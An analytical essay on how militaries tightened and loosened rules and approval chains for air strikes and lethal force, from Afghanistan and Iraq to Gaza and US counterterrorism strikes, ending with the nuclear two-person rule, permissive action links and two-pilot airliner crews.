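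Major General Nick Carter, the British commander in southern Afghanistan, proposed a medal for soldiers who held their fire when appropriate, but the idea never won broad support within ISAF. Armies had traditionally rewarded soldiers for aggressive action, and many of the troops had learned to fight that way in Iraq. An American infantry officer said that the first directives were the hardest to accept because units had previously had "total freedom of maneuver".

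Soldiers found restraint harder to accept when a comrade had just been shot. A Ranger company commander described a mission on which another company came under fire from a two-storey compound and one Ranger was badly wounded. The Rangers fired grenades, machine guns and shoulder-launched rockets, but the walls were too thick. They asked to use a Hellfire missile from an Apache helicopter, but were refused and ordered to return to base. Such missions, the commander said, were "the hardest to explain to the guys who were risking all". Felter and Shapiro do not say who refused the missile or on what grounds. One possible reason is that the directive's wording protected self-defence where troops had no other option, and a unit that could withdraw arguably had one.

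Some troops complied with the directives for reasons other than agreement. Another Ranger commander thought his men did so largely because they feared getting their unit into trouble. Villagers could say anything after a raid, and an inquiry ordered by Karzai might accept their account. McChrystal observed that soldiers who had spent a long time among Afghans were the most likely to understand the policy. Some Afghan soldiers also disliked the policy because they depended on American firepower and resented seeing it withheld.

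In June 2010 gunmen ambushed a small American convoy at night on the edge of Kandahar. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Will Petraeus Change the Rules for Shooting Back?* (2010), soldiers could see the muzzle flashes but thought they had to identify the gunman before they fired. They waited for an officer to approve over the radio, and by then the attackers had gone. Marines in Helmand told the same reporter that they could not shoot until someone shot at them, even as they watched people prepare an attack. A coalition spokesman replied that NATO's rules of engagement had never changed and that some troops had probably misread the directives. The American rules discussed earlier do let soldiers respond to hostile intent before the first shot, so either someone had narrowed the rule for these Marines or they had misunderstood it.

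Troops also blamed the directive for failures that had other causes. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed an American and Afghan patrol near Ganjgal, in the east of the country, and killed five Americans, eight Afghan troops and an interpreter. The patrol had spent two hours calling for support, and some survivors believed the new rules had kept it from coming. The US Army's investigators blamed poor planning and weak leadership at the command post, where nobody reassigned aircraft from another operation. Kolenda and colleagues accept that finding but argue that ISAF still had to deal with the belief, because soldiers who think a rule is getting them killed will resist it whether or not they are right.

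### The restrictions that Petraeus removed

Soldiers' complaints went up the chain of command, and some reached members of Congress. When General David Petraeus came before the Senate in mid-2010 to be confirmed as McChrystal's successor, senators asked him why units were applying the directive differently. He promised a review.

Petraeus found the directives generally sound, but some subordinate commanders had added their own restrictions, and some units had "excessive" layers of approval. A request to strike a moving target might pass through several headquarters while the target got away. Neither McChrystal nor the US government had ordered these extra steps.

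As in practical drift, different units had departed from the written rule in different ways, but these units had drifted towards more checking. Snook expected the managers who write the rules to overtighten them after an accident, but here the tightening happened further down the chain of command. A plausible reason is that a commander could expect an investigation after killing civilians but seldom after letting a fighter escape. The Pulitzer Center found some support for this. Officers complained that after reports of civilian deaths in one area, people there came to regard night raids as forbidden, although units elsewhere still carried them out.

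Petraeus issued his own directive on 1 August 2010. According to ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010), no subordinate could restrict the guidance further without his approval. A commander approving a strike now had to determine that no civilians were present. If he could not assess the risk to civilians, the strike was prohibited, with two exceptions concerning danger to ISAF and Afghan forces. Petraeus also called it a moral imperative to protect civilians and to use every asset to help troops "in a tough spot".

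Observers disagreed about whether Petraeus had tightened or loosened the rules. Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2010) reported that he had "doubled down" on McChrystal's orders and added restrictions. Felter and Shapiro think he gave more weight to protecting troops, because McChrystal had been readier to let soldiers bear risk for the sake of civilians. APA's *Petraeus clarifies rules on Afghan air strikes* relayed a Reuters report in which American officials said he had clarified the rules without rewriting them. Each reading is partly right, because Petraeus raised the written standard for an ordinary strike but removed the unwritten restrictions added to it. A unit that had been following McChrystal's text therefore faced tighter rules, while a unit under a very cautious commander may have faced looser ones.

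Petraeus's order unusually set a maximum as well as a minimum for oversight. Commanders may normally tighten the limits set by law and rules of engagement. Petraeus reserved that power for himself, which made the rule more uniform but stopped local commanders from adding checks that local conditions might have justified.

### Allen, Dunford and Karzai's ban

Allen tightened the rules again on 30 November 2011. Besides the presumption of civilian status, he required an investigation of every alleged civilian casualty and of any engagement that seemed to breach the directive, even if nobody was hurt. The second requirement let commanders learn from skipped checks that had done no harm. The next day he issued a separate directive to reduce the disruption and concern that night operations caused.

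Some commanders feared that Allen's restrictions would limit them too much. He answered with data showing that most of ISAF's bombs and shells fell in open country, away from villages, where the restrictions would change little. The mistakes came from the much smaller number of strikes in populated places, where, he argued, troops usually had other options. By his account, the commanders came to agree. *Air power in Afghanistan* (Perkins, 2014) links a further "Allen order" of 2012 to an air strike at Sajawand.

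General Joseph Dunford, Allen's successor, kept these procedures. In February 2013 a NATO air strike requested by Afghan forces killed ten civilians in Konar province, and Karzai issued a decree that barred Afghan forces from requesting such support in residential areas. Dunford supported the decree, which did not restrict ISAF's own requests, and said that the coalition could still operate effectively. Karzai had been asking for changes since 2005, and this was the first in the series that he ordered himself.

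Compliance could slip even when commanders had not relaxed the rules. In October 2015, after a smaller mission had replaced ISAF, an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz. US investigators found that the ground commander lacked the authority to direct the attack and had relied mainly on information from Afghan partners, and that American personnel had broken the rules of engagement. Kolenda and colleagues took the attack as evidence that skill in sparing civilians is "perishable" when leaders stop attending to it.

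### The loosening of 2017 and the decline of 2020

Mother Jones' *After Trump Loosened the Rules of Engagement* reports that in October 2017 the US defence secretary, James Mattis, told lawmakers the administration had removed restrictions that "did not allow us to employ the air power fully". American aircraft no longer had to wait until friendly troops were in contact with the enemy before striking. Klein had stretched a similar condition in 2009 when he declared troops in contact to get aircraft back over the sandbank. Under the new rule, a commander who wanted to strike Taliban fighters would have had less reason to make such a claim.

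The change removed the contact rule, but a person still had to approve each strike. Mattis justified it by what air power could achieve and did not claim that experience had shown the rule to be unnecessary for protecting civilians. In that respect, the change fits the definition of erosion. Unlike the pilots over Iraq or the managers at NASA, though, senior leaders made this change openly.

Strikes and civilian deaths rose. Neta Crawford, a political scientist who co-directs the Costs of War project at Brown University, attributed the rise in deaths to the relaxed rules and thought the administration was trying to push the Taliban into negotiations. *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties* (Gul, 2020) reports that the US military called her analysis "one-sided" and disputed her data. But the military's spokesman complained mainly that she had ignored civilians killed by insurgents,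 which does not answer her point about the rules.

On 29 February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement on the withdrawal of American troops. American strikes declined, while the Afghan air force flew more missions against the Taliban. A force with less training in avoiding civilian harm was now responsible for many of the strikes, so the decline in American strikes did not mean that air strikes overall were more closely controlled.

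### Does fear of losing explain the changes?

Crawford also argues that the cycle occurs because forces loosen their rules when they fear losing, and tighten them under outside pressure once they are convinced that civilian harm hurts the mission.

The second half of Crawford's explanation fits the years up to 2009 well. Karzai, the United Nations and human rights groups pressed ISAF for years with little effect. Petraeus recalled that commanders would apologise for one incident and promise it would not happen again, then at first insist that the victims of the next were insurgents. ISAF enforced its restrictions seriously only when it had a commander who believed that civilian deaths were making it lose the war. The long delay suggests, as Crawford's account implies, that outside pressure was not enough by itself.

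But 2009 is also the year that fits the first half of Crawford's explanation least well. Insurgent attacks were rising steeply and ISAF's leaders plainly feared defeat, yet they tightened the rules. McChrystal said that if ISAF did not change how Afghans saw its use of power, "then we were going to lose them". Fear of losing seems to make commanders change the rules, but whether they tighten or loosen them depends on what they think is losing the war. McChrystal blamed too much force. In June 2017 Mattis told senators that the United States was not winning, and a few months later he described restrictions on air power as an obstacle. Crawford's explanation works better with this amendment, but it then predicts little unless one knows beforehand what a commander believes. One could have known McChrystal's view, since by his own account he had been arguing it for years.

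The changes of 2010 fit Crawford's explanation less well. Congress also applied outside pressure, but for fewer restrictions, because its members feared for the soldiers. Petraeus responded to both sides, which makes his directive hard to classify. Crawford's explanation does not cover the extra restrictions he removed at all, because she describes what a force decides, and these restrictions came from scattered officers whose own careers were at stake.

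Allen's directive supports her point about conviction but not the idea that tightening the rules requires a crisis. He wrote that the campaign had achieved "extraordinary success" over the past year and tightened the rules anyway. The 2013 ban is a simpler case of outside pressure, and Dunford could accept it easily if he really thought he would lose little by it.

American forces carried out fewer air strikes in 2020 because their government had made a deal with the Taliban. The decline did not require a new concern for civilians or a new view of the mission, so it does not fit an explanation based on either. Bargaining explains it better, and perhaps part of what happened in 2017 as well. Washington used air strikes to gain leverage over the Taliban and reduced the strikes once it had an agreement. Crawford suggested that the Afghan government was increasing its strikes in 2020 to gain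 leverage in its own talks.

All of these judgements rest on redacted documents. The military withheld the most important lines, which set out when McChrystal and Petraeus allowed strikes on homes or in places where civilians might be present. If Petraeus had widened those exceptions while tightening the public test, the released text would look the same. The generals also wrote the public portions partly to persuade. American troops, the American public and the Afghan president wanted to hear different things, and Petraeus said that his directive was meant to reassure all of them.

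The order of some events is uncertain. ISAF dates Petraeus's directive to 1 August 2010, Felter and Shapiro date it to July, and Kolenda and colleagues date it to June, before he took command. No published record lists the restrictions that subordinates added or the strikes that commanders refused, so what we know about them comes from interviews with people who had reasons to defend or attack the policy.

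In March 2020 the US military also stopped publishing its regular summaries of air strikes. Outsiders could still follow the United Nations' casualty reports, which showed that American strikes had almost stopped harming civilians. But nobody could tell from those reports alone whether commanders were applying a stricter test to each strike or ordering fewer strikes.

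## Whether other campaigns show the same cycle

In Afghanistan, American leaders tightened the rules on force when they thought civilian deaths were losing the war, and loosened them when they thought the rules were holding them back. Of four other cases, only the shooting of drivers at checkpoints in Iraq follows this pattern closely.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | What moved | What reversed it |
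|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq checkpoints, 2005–06 | Shootings of civilians, Iraqi protests | US commanders in Iraq | Practice, towards more care | No known reversal, but equipment and training stayed short |
| Islamic State, 2015–17 | Fleeting targets, then heavy Iraqi losses | Pentagon and commanders in Iraq | Approval authority, downwards | Nothing during the battle; a reform plan in 2022 |
| US strikes outside war zones, 2013–25 | Mostly a change of president | The president | Text and approval authority, both ways | The next president from the other party |
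| Gaza, from October 2023 | The Hamas attack | Israel's high command | Approval authority and the number of civilians put at risk | Partial tightening from November 2023 |

### Checkpoints and convoys in Iraq

American soldiers in Iraq faced a constant threat from suicide car bombs. If a car came too close to a checkpoint or convoy, they had to signal the driver to stop, then fire warning shots, and only then shoot to kill. The army called this sequence escalation of force. The Los Angeles Times, in *Shots to the Heart of Iraq*, described how easily it failed. Troops often signalled "stop" with a clenched fist, while Iraqi drivers expected an open hand. Drivers had to stay 100 yards from a convoy, but a convoy could merge into traffic right beside them.

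On 4 March 2005, soldiers at a temporary roadblock killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer, and wounded Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist whom kidnappers had just released. The army's investigator found no negligence and recommended no discipline, according to DVIDS's *Investigation Finds Italian Officer's Death a 'Tragic Accident'*. But the investigation also revealed that the army had no written rules for this kind of roadblock, so practice could not have drifted from a written procedure. The unit had learned the job from the soldiers it was replacing, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *An Army That Learns From Its Mistakes*.

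That summer the Iraqi government publicly criticised the shootings. Baghdad's police had reports that American forces killed 33 unarmed civilians in the capital between 1 May and 12 July. JCOA later counted more than 500 civilian casualties from escalation of force across Iraq in the first half of 2005. By its account, American forces tried harder to prevent such casualties from the middle of the year, and observers widely judged the effort a success. In July, commanders also began to track the incidents.

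Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who became second-in-command in Iraq in January 2006, believed that each mistaken shooting created more people who would attack his troops. When soldiers complained that he was changing the rules of engagement, he denied it. "I'm trying to prepare soldiers better," he said in Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006). He had lasers tested for getting drivers' attention, and told gunners to count the people in a car because suicide bombers seldom brought passengers. In April he ordered an investigation of every serious casualty. Civilian deaths fell from about seven a week in 2005 to four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June, according to military figures in a Reuters report by Macdonald (2006). The 2005 figure is uncertain because the military doubted its earlier counts, but the decline during 2006 is based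 on better tracking.

This case resembles Afghanistan in 2009, with years of complaints followed by a general who thought the killings were making the war harder to win. But Chiarelli used a different method, trying to give junior soldiers at checkpoints more time and better information before they decided whether to fire. A human-approval requirement would have been useless there because they had only seconds to decide.

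### Approval moves down before Mosul

Before a strike, American planners estimate the likely civilian harm. The more they expect, the higher the rank that must approve the strike, according to Lawfare. Early in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, nearly every strike that put civilians at risk went to the four-star commander of US Central Command in Florida for approval. From late 2015, the Pentagon moved many of these decisions to the general in charge in Iraq, and some to officers below him, according to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016). Commanders had asked for this authority because they could lose a target while waiting for an answer, i360Gov reported.

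Colonel Steve Warren, a military spokesman, explained how the delegation worked. Headquarters would see the same type of target, such as oil trucks, many times and eventually tell the officers below, "You don't need to show us that anymore." He said this would not lead to more civilian casualties.

His reasoning appeals to experience with similar strikes, as a justified relaxation would, but the military had little idea how many civilians those strikes had killed. It acknowledged at least 26 deaths from more than 40,000 bombs. *Through the Rubble* (PAX and Airwars, 2020) reports that as of May 2016 the military was not assessing 60% of the incidents in which people alleged civilian casualties. Headquarters could learn from repeated strikes that a type of target was genuine and that bombs destroyed it, but not how often the bombs also killed bystanders.

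A further step came during the battle for Mosul, which began in October 2016. US officials said 500 Iraqi troops were killed and about 3,000 wounded in the eastern half of the city, while PAX and Airwars give 4,000 to 6,000 killed or injured in Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service alone. Critics partly blamed the strict rules on air support. The Washington Times (2017) reported that a directive of 26 December, attributed to the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, streamlined requests for strikes. Some coalition troops could now call in aircraft without going through a "strike cell", a command post that had approved strikes from Baghdad. Townsend told Time that he had also started moving American advisers from Iraqi division headquarters to brigade headquarters, closer to the fighting. As a result, some of the people who could now call in strikes worked alongside the units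 that were taking the losses.

Pentagon officials said the rules of engagement had not changed. One military press officer told a reporter that only procedures had, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed*. In Anchorage Daily News' *U.S. probably had a role in Mosul civilian deaths, commander says* (2017), Townsend called the changes "minor adjustments" and a return to normal offensive doctrine after an unusually centralised start. He had a point, since American forces still had to approve any strike the Iraqis requested. But moving approval to a lower rank can matter as much as rewriting a rule. Townsend loosened approval while his superiors said the rules of engagement were the same, much as Chiarelli had tightened practice in Iraq without changing them.

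On 17 March 2017 coalition aircraft bombed a building in western Mosul to kill two snipers on its roof, and at least 105 civilians died. Townsend denied that the new procedures had played a part. The analyst Larry Lewis, who had also written JCOA's study, noted in *Lesson from Mosul and Raqqa* that the planners did not know civilians were inside. A more senior officer with the same information might well have approved the strike too, so an extra approval step could have helped only if someone had used the delay to check again for civilians.

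The evidence on the wider effect of delegation is suggestive. PAX and Airwars quote Anand Gopal, a reporter who was documenting deaths in eastern Mosul, as saying that within 15 days the difference "was like night and day". The battle had not yet reached the crowded western half of the city, so the terrain there cannot explain the change. But Gopal dated the change from 20 December, six days before the reported directive, and acknowledged that the tempo of strikes also mattered. Hal Brands, a former Pentagon adviser, blamed the later rise in deaths on a combination of looser rules, hard urban fighting and a brutal enemy, according to CSBA's *Pentagon Defends Targeting as Reports of Civilian Death Tolls Rise*.

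Lewis found that the rate of civilian casualties rose during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, Islamic State's capital in Syria, and that no one monitored it and adjusted operations in response. In Afghanistan in early 2011, by contrast, he had noticed from ISAF's data that some types of operation were becoming more dangerous for civilians. He told ISAF, which adjusted those operations, and the trend quickly reversed. The coalition fighting Islamic State set up a casualty cell in December 2016, the same month as Townsend's directive, and the cell went on to review thousands of allegations. But the military kept its records on scattered servers and could not look across them for lessons, according to *Civilian Casualties*, an account of a study of the battle for Raqqa. One investigator had to fly to another country to retrieve a database.

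The coalition was winning, so fear of losing does not explain the loosening before Mosul very well. But it was winning slowly, and its Iraqi partners were dying in large numbers.

### Strikes outside declared war zones

The United States has also used drones and special forces against suspected militants in countries such as Somalia and Yemen, where presidents have set the rules. President Obama's 2013 guidance required "near certainty" that a strike would not kill civilians, and allowed strikes only against people who posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. In 2017 President Trump dropped the threat requirement and let commanders approve strikes under a plan for each country. President Biden's October 2022 policy required the president's permission and near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, according to Kokotakis (2023).

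Trump rescinded Biden's policy on 30 January 2025, ten days after returning to office, and reinstated his own 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). In February his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that eased the limits on air strikes and raids. Senior officers could now strike without White House approval if the government had already designated the targets as terrorists, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*. Hegseth publicly confirmed the change, which also widened the range of people commanders could target beyond the leaders of terrorist organisations, according to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*.

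The administration gave an operational reason. The Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* quotes a statement saying that "Biden-era bureaucracy" had kept troops from doing their job. The administration offered no measurement to show that the old checks were unnecessary, so this too was erosion. But the timing suggests that the president and his advisers already held this view when they took office. Both loosenings and the tightening under Biden followed elections, whereas in Afghanistan and Iraq the changes usually followed an incident or the arrival of a new general.

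A rule that needs only a president's signature is easy to restore as well as to remove. In 2025, Trump could reuse the 2017 text instead of negotiating or drafting a new policy. A later president could bring back the 2022 text just as quickly.

### Israel's orders after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. By one o'clock that afternoon, Israel's high command had loosened its rules for strikes. Its order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians each time. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that they would hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk up to five deaths, and only rarely ten or more. The New York Times revealed the order in December 2024, in *Israel Loosened Its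 Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, after reviewing military records and interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials.

Israel and the United States both use expected civilian deaths to decide who must approve a strike. Raising the threshold therefore has the same effect as delegating authority, because junior officers can approve more strikes alone. A second Israeli order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The high command removed that limit two days later. Officers also had many more targets to choose from, including some that AI systems had helped to identify.

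The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules after the attack, but said that its forces had consistently used lawful methods and that the conflict was unprecedented and hardly comparable with others. A senior officer told the newspaper that the leadership had believed Israel's existence was in danger. The law of armed conflict sets no fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths, so a higher limit is not unlawful in itself. Each strike must still meet the proportionality test, and an officer who treats 20 as a standing allowance would not be applying it. The orders alone do not show how often officers did so.

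From November, amid an international outcry, Israel began to save ammunition and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. Outside pressure only partly reversed the loosening, and the rules remained much looser than before the war. Crawford's suggestion that armies loosen their rules when they fear losing fits this case better than the others.

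### When the population's support is not the prize

In Iraq in 2006 and Afghanistan in 2009, generals restrained their troops to keep the population's support. In *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (2016), Kolenda, who had commanded troops in Afghanistan, gave an example of what could happen when that support was lost. Elders in his district told him that a local leader who had once supported American forces started an insurrection after a personal rival tricked the Americans into hunting him.

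That reason was weaker in the other three cases. The coalition had to take Mosul from a group that trapped residents in their homes and shot at those who fled. Its success depended more on how many Iraqi infantry survived than on what residents thought of the air strikes. Drone crews did not have to patrol the villages they bombed. Israel set out to destroy Hamas, not to win over the people of Gaza. No field commanders in these cases tightened the rules in the belief that restraint would help them win. Any tightening came from presidents or followed foreign criticism.

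Restraint can serve other military purposes. In *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) rejected the idea that protecting civilians hampers an army. They argued that in a war against another major power, sparing civilians would help hold alliances together and give the enemy less material for propaganda. They also drew on more than 2,000 real cases of civilian harm. Often, someone had known a detail that would have stopped the attack but had not passed it on to the people who needed it. Sharing such information would help an army hit the right targets, whatever it thought of the local population.

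These benefits are harder for a commander to see than a drop in roadside bombs. A damaged alliance takes longer to show up, and nobody can trace it to one strike. Lewis and colleagues wrote their study at the Pentagon's request, and no recent American war has been large enough to test its findings. Kolenda admitted in 2016 that the United States had no systematic way to tell whether its restrictions in Iraq, Syria or Yemen were helping or hurting, and opponents of the restrictions lacked that evidence too.

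### Why the lessons did not travel

Forces did not learn from one another even where restraint plainly suited the mission. JCOA found that the lessons of Iraq's checkpoints did not appear to have reached Afghanistan. ISAF's troops had to discover again that drivers misunderstood their warnings, several years after Chiarelli had started handing out lasers. ISAF's lessons about air strikes also did not reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011.

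Lessons stayed within one campaign partly because of how soldiers learned them. The unit that killed Calipari had picked up its methods from the unit before it, and habits passed on this way stay in one place. ISAF wrote its lessons down, but only in tactical directives for the war in Afghanistan and in training courses for units going there. Libya was also a different kind of campaign, because NATO had no supporting ground force there and so could not have sent soldiers to check a bombed house, as Allen required in Afghanistan.

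JCOA's main explanation was that nobody was in charge of addressing the problem. Progress in Afghanistan depended on people at ISAF and the Joint Staff who pressed for changes there, but no one had the same job for American operations as a whole. JCOA recommended in 2013 that the military appoint someone to that role. In 2016 President Obama ordered the government to monitor civilian casualties in all its operations, but Lewis found that nobody was carrying out that part of the order.

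### The American civilian-harm programme and its reduction

Nine years later, the Pentagon created something like the owner that JCOA had wanted. Congress had required a policy on civilian harm in 2019, and pressure grew after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In 2022 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and train staff, and placed advisers in all the combatant commands, which run operations in each region. Congress then wrote the Center into law, according to CIVIC, which campaigns for civilians in war.

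The second Trump administration began to dismantle the programme almost immediately. On its first day, officials already had an order to plan the Center's "disestablishment", the Daily Herald reported, although formally closing it required the consent of Congress. In March 2025 staff learned that both the Center and the Pentagon's policy office for civilian harm would close, according to Ismay and Khan's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the legal requirement. A year later the department's inspector general found that officials had proposed eliminating or sharply reducing major parts of the plan, and the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee told the army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now" (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*).

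Before he made the cuts, Hegseth polled his top commanders on three options: cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small central office, or abolishing the programme. Every commander opposed the cuts, the reporter Megan Rose told NPR in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel, 2026). They said the programme helped them do their jobs and cited a moral interest in protecting civilians. Most of them were not running a counterinsurgency, so their answers are evidence that officers can value such checks even when they are not competing for a population's support. The order to cut came from above them, whereas in Mosul field commanders had asked for more authority.

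The administration argues that "lethality", Hegseth's stated priority, wins wars and that layers of review keep commanders from using force in time. The delays were real. Warren had complained about them in 2016, under a Democratic president, and Petraeus had found excessive approvals in Afghanistan. The law of armed conflict also still binds every commander, with or without an adviser in the headquarters. But these are better reasons to shorten the chain of approval than to dismiss the staff who count casualties and study mistakes. Those staff may even help a commander show that a restriction is unnecessary, as Allen did when he used ISAF's data to calm officers' fears about his directive.

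Critics of the cuts point to the civilian deaths that followed. American forces have killed hundreds of civilians since then, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 165 people, most of them under 12, according to Iranian health officials. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm of the past year. That is plausible but hard to test, because the United States also fought more intensively in Yemen and Iran than it had before, and the administration had lowered the level of approval for lethal force at about the same time. Some of these officials had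 also helped to build the programme.

By mid-2026 little of it was working, and the inspector general described the effort as largely "inactive", according to ProPublica. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026) reported that about two dozen of the nearly 200 staff remained. If those figures are right, the cut was nearly 90%, well beyond the 65% in the mildest option that the commanders had rejected.

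Before 2022, each war had its own reforms, and the lessons were lost whenever a war ended, but no single official could have removed them all at once. Giving the reforms a permanent owner helped preserve the lessons but also made it possible for one defence secretary to remove them. The law protected the Center's existence better than its staff and budget, so it slowed Hegseth less than its drafters must have hoped. It did leave something to rebuild, however. In August 2026, after the deaths in Iran and Yemen had brought heavy criticism, the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration, Rose and Allam reported. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the following month an international group on protecting civilians, which the United States had co-founded, met at NATO headquarters in Brussels without an American delegation.

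## Approval rules that held: nuclear weapons and airliners

Researchers study the rules on air strikes and checkpoints partly because commanders kept changing them, so those cases alone may make oversight requirements look more fragile than they are. Two other requirements have lasted for decades. The United States does not let anyone work on or launch a nuclear weapon alone, and airlines put two pilots in the cockpit.

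### Two people and a lock

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never at any other time, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a U.S. Department of Defense handbook. The two-person rule supports the second requirement. Under U.S. Air Force regulations, units that work with nuclear weapons mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening, know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. The Department of Defense also bars from these teams anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about how someone might bypass a weapon's protections. To launch a missile, two officers must turn two keys within a short interval, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both, according to The President and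 the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

According to *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, from The President and the Bomb, crews may break the rule only when there is an immediate threat to people's safety or to a weapon's security, and war exercises do not count as emergencies. At Kunduz, Colonel Klein got his aircraft back by declaring a kind of emergency himself. By excluding exercises, the Air Force ruled out one likely pretext in advance.

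The President alone decides whether a launch is wise. The two officers only check that the order is authentic and carry it out. Checking an order takes much less judgement than deciding whether villagers are standing near a fuel tanker, which may be one reason the rule has been easier to keep.

The locks, called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from being armed without a code. The soldiers guarding the weapon need not have that code. By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons among its NATO allies in Europe, and officials feared that an ally might seize one or that a psychotic person might try to fire one. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further deliveries until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, both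 American and allied (The White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough given what operations required. Officials changed the engineers' first name for the device, "prescribed action link", to make it sound less restrictive. The Chiefs' objection had some merit, because a unit whose code arrived late could not fire. But the decision belonged to the President, who did not have to meet the services' readiness targets. He also acted on a congressional committee's report rather than waiting for a disaster, which most of the accident theories discussed earlier would not have predicted.

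Locks came more slowly to the Minuteman missiles based in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon postponed a decision on them until it had a feasibility report, according to The President and the Bomb's *Permissive link for Minuteman*. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later wrote that once the missiles had locks, Strategic Air Command set every code to zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied that crews ever used such a code. If Blair was right, the locks provided no real check for years because Strategic Air Command, which disliked them, also chose the codes.

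### Six warheads at Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared to send old cruise missiles, without nuclear warheads, to a base in Louisiana. By mistake they loaded six that still had their warheads. A B-52 bomber flew them there the next day, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed.

Several teams handled the missiles, with nobody working alone, and each team should have checked them. But the officer who inspected the bomber's load before take-off looked only at the harmless missiles under the other wing. The Air Force's investigators found that airmen had replaced the official schedule for moving missiles with an informal one, and blamed weakening adherence to weapons-handling standards. This is close to practical drift. It also fits Rasmussen's warning about backup safeguards, since each team could assume that another had looked.

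The mistake did not unlock the warheads, so it did not test the physical barriers to a detonation. It showed that a two-person rule can remain in force, with both people present, after they have stopped checking. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force dismissed several commanders. In 2008, after it emerged that the service had also shipped missile parts to Taiwan by mistake, the defence secretary removed its top general and top civilian. An embarrassing near miss was enough to restore attention here, perhaps because everyone could imagine what might have happened.

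### Promises about launch decisions

Nuclear states have also made promises about AI. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi of China agreed on the same principle in November 2024, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further, demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations. The resolution, which is not binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear states voted against it, and the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

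RSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France objected to the text because it left out AI's possible benefits, and that Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. They were declining to let others set the terms, and the votes don't show that the nuclear states want machines to decide. They continued to decline in 2026. *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI and nuclear weapons. On 4 December, 75 countries that have renounced nuclear weapons called for human control at a UN conference that all nine nuclear states boycotted (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

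The promises also leave open what human control means. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems still rely on people to interpret a possible launch, but that the Pentagon is exploring AI that would combine and analyse the data for them. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing data. A president who ordered a launch because software had misread the sensors would still have kept the promise. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Until states make such agreements, outsiders can't tell whether anyone is keeping the promises, so the promises shouldn't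 be grouped with the keys and locks.

### Why airliners still carry two pilots

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Airliners once also carried a flight engineer and, before that, a navigator and a radio operator. Automation took over their work. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new jets, and the number has stayed at two since then.

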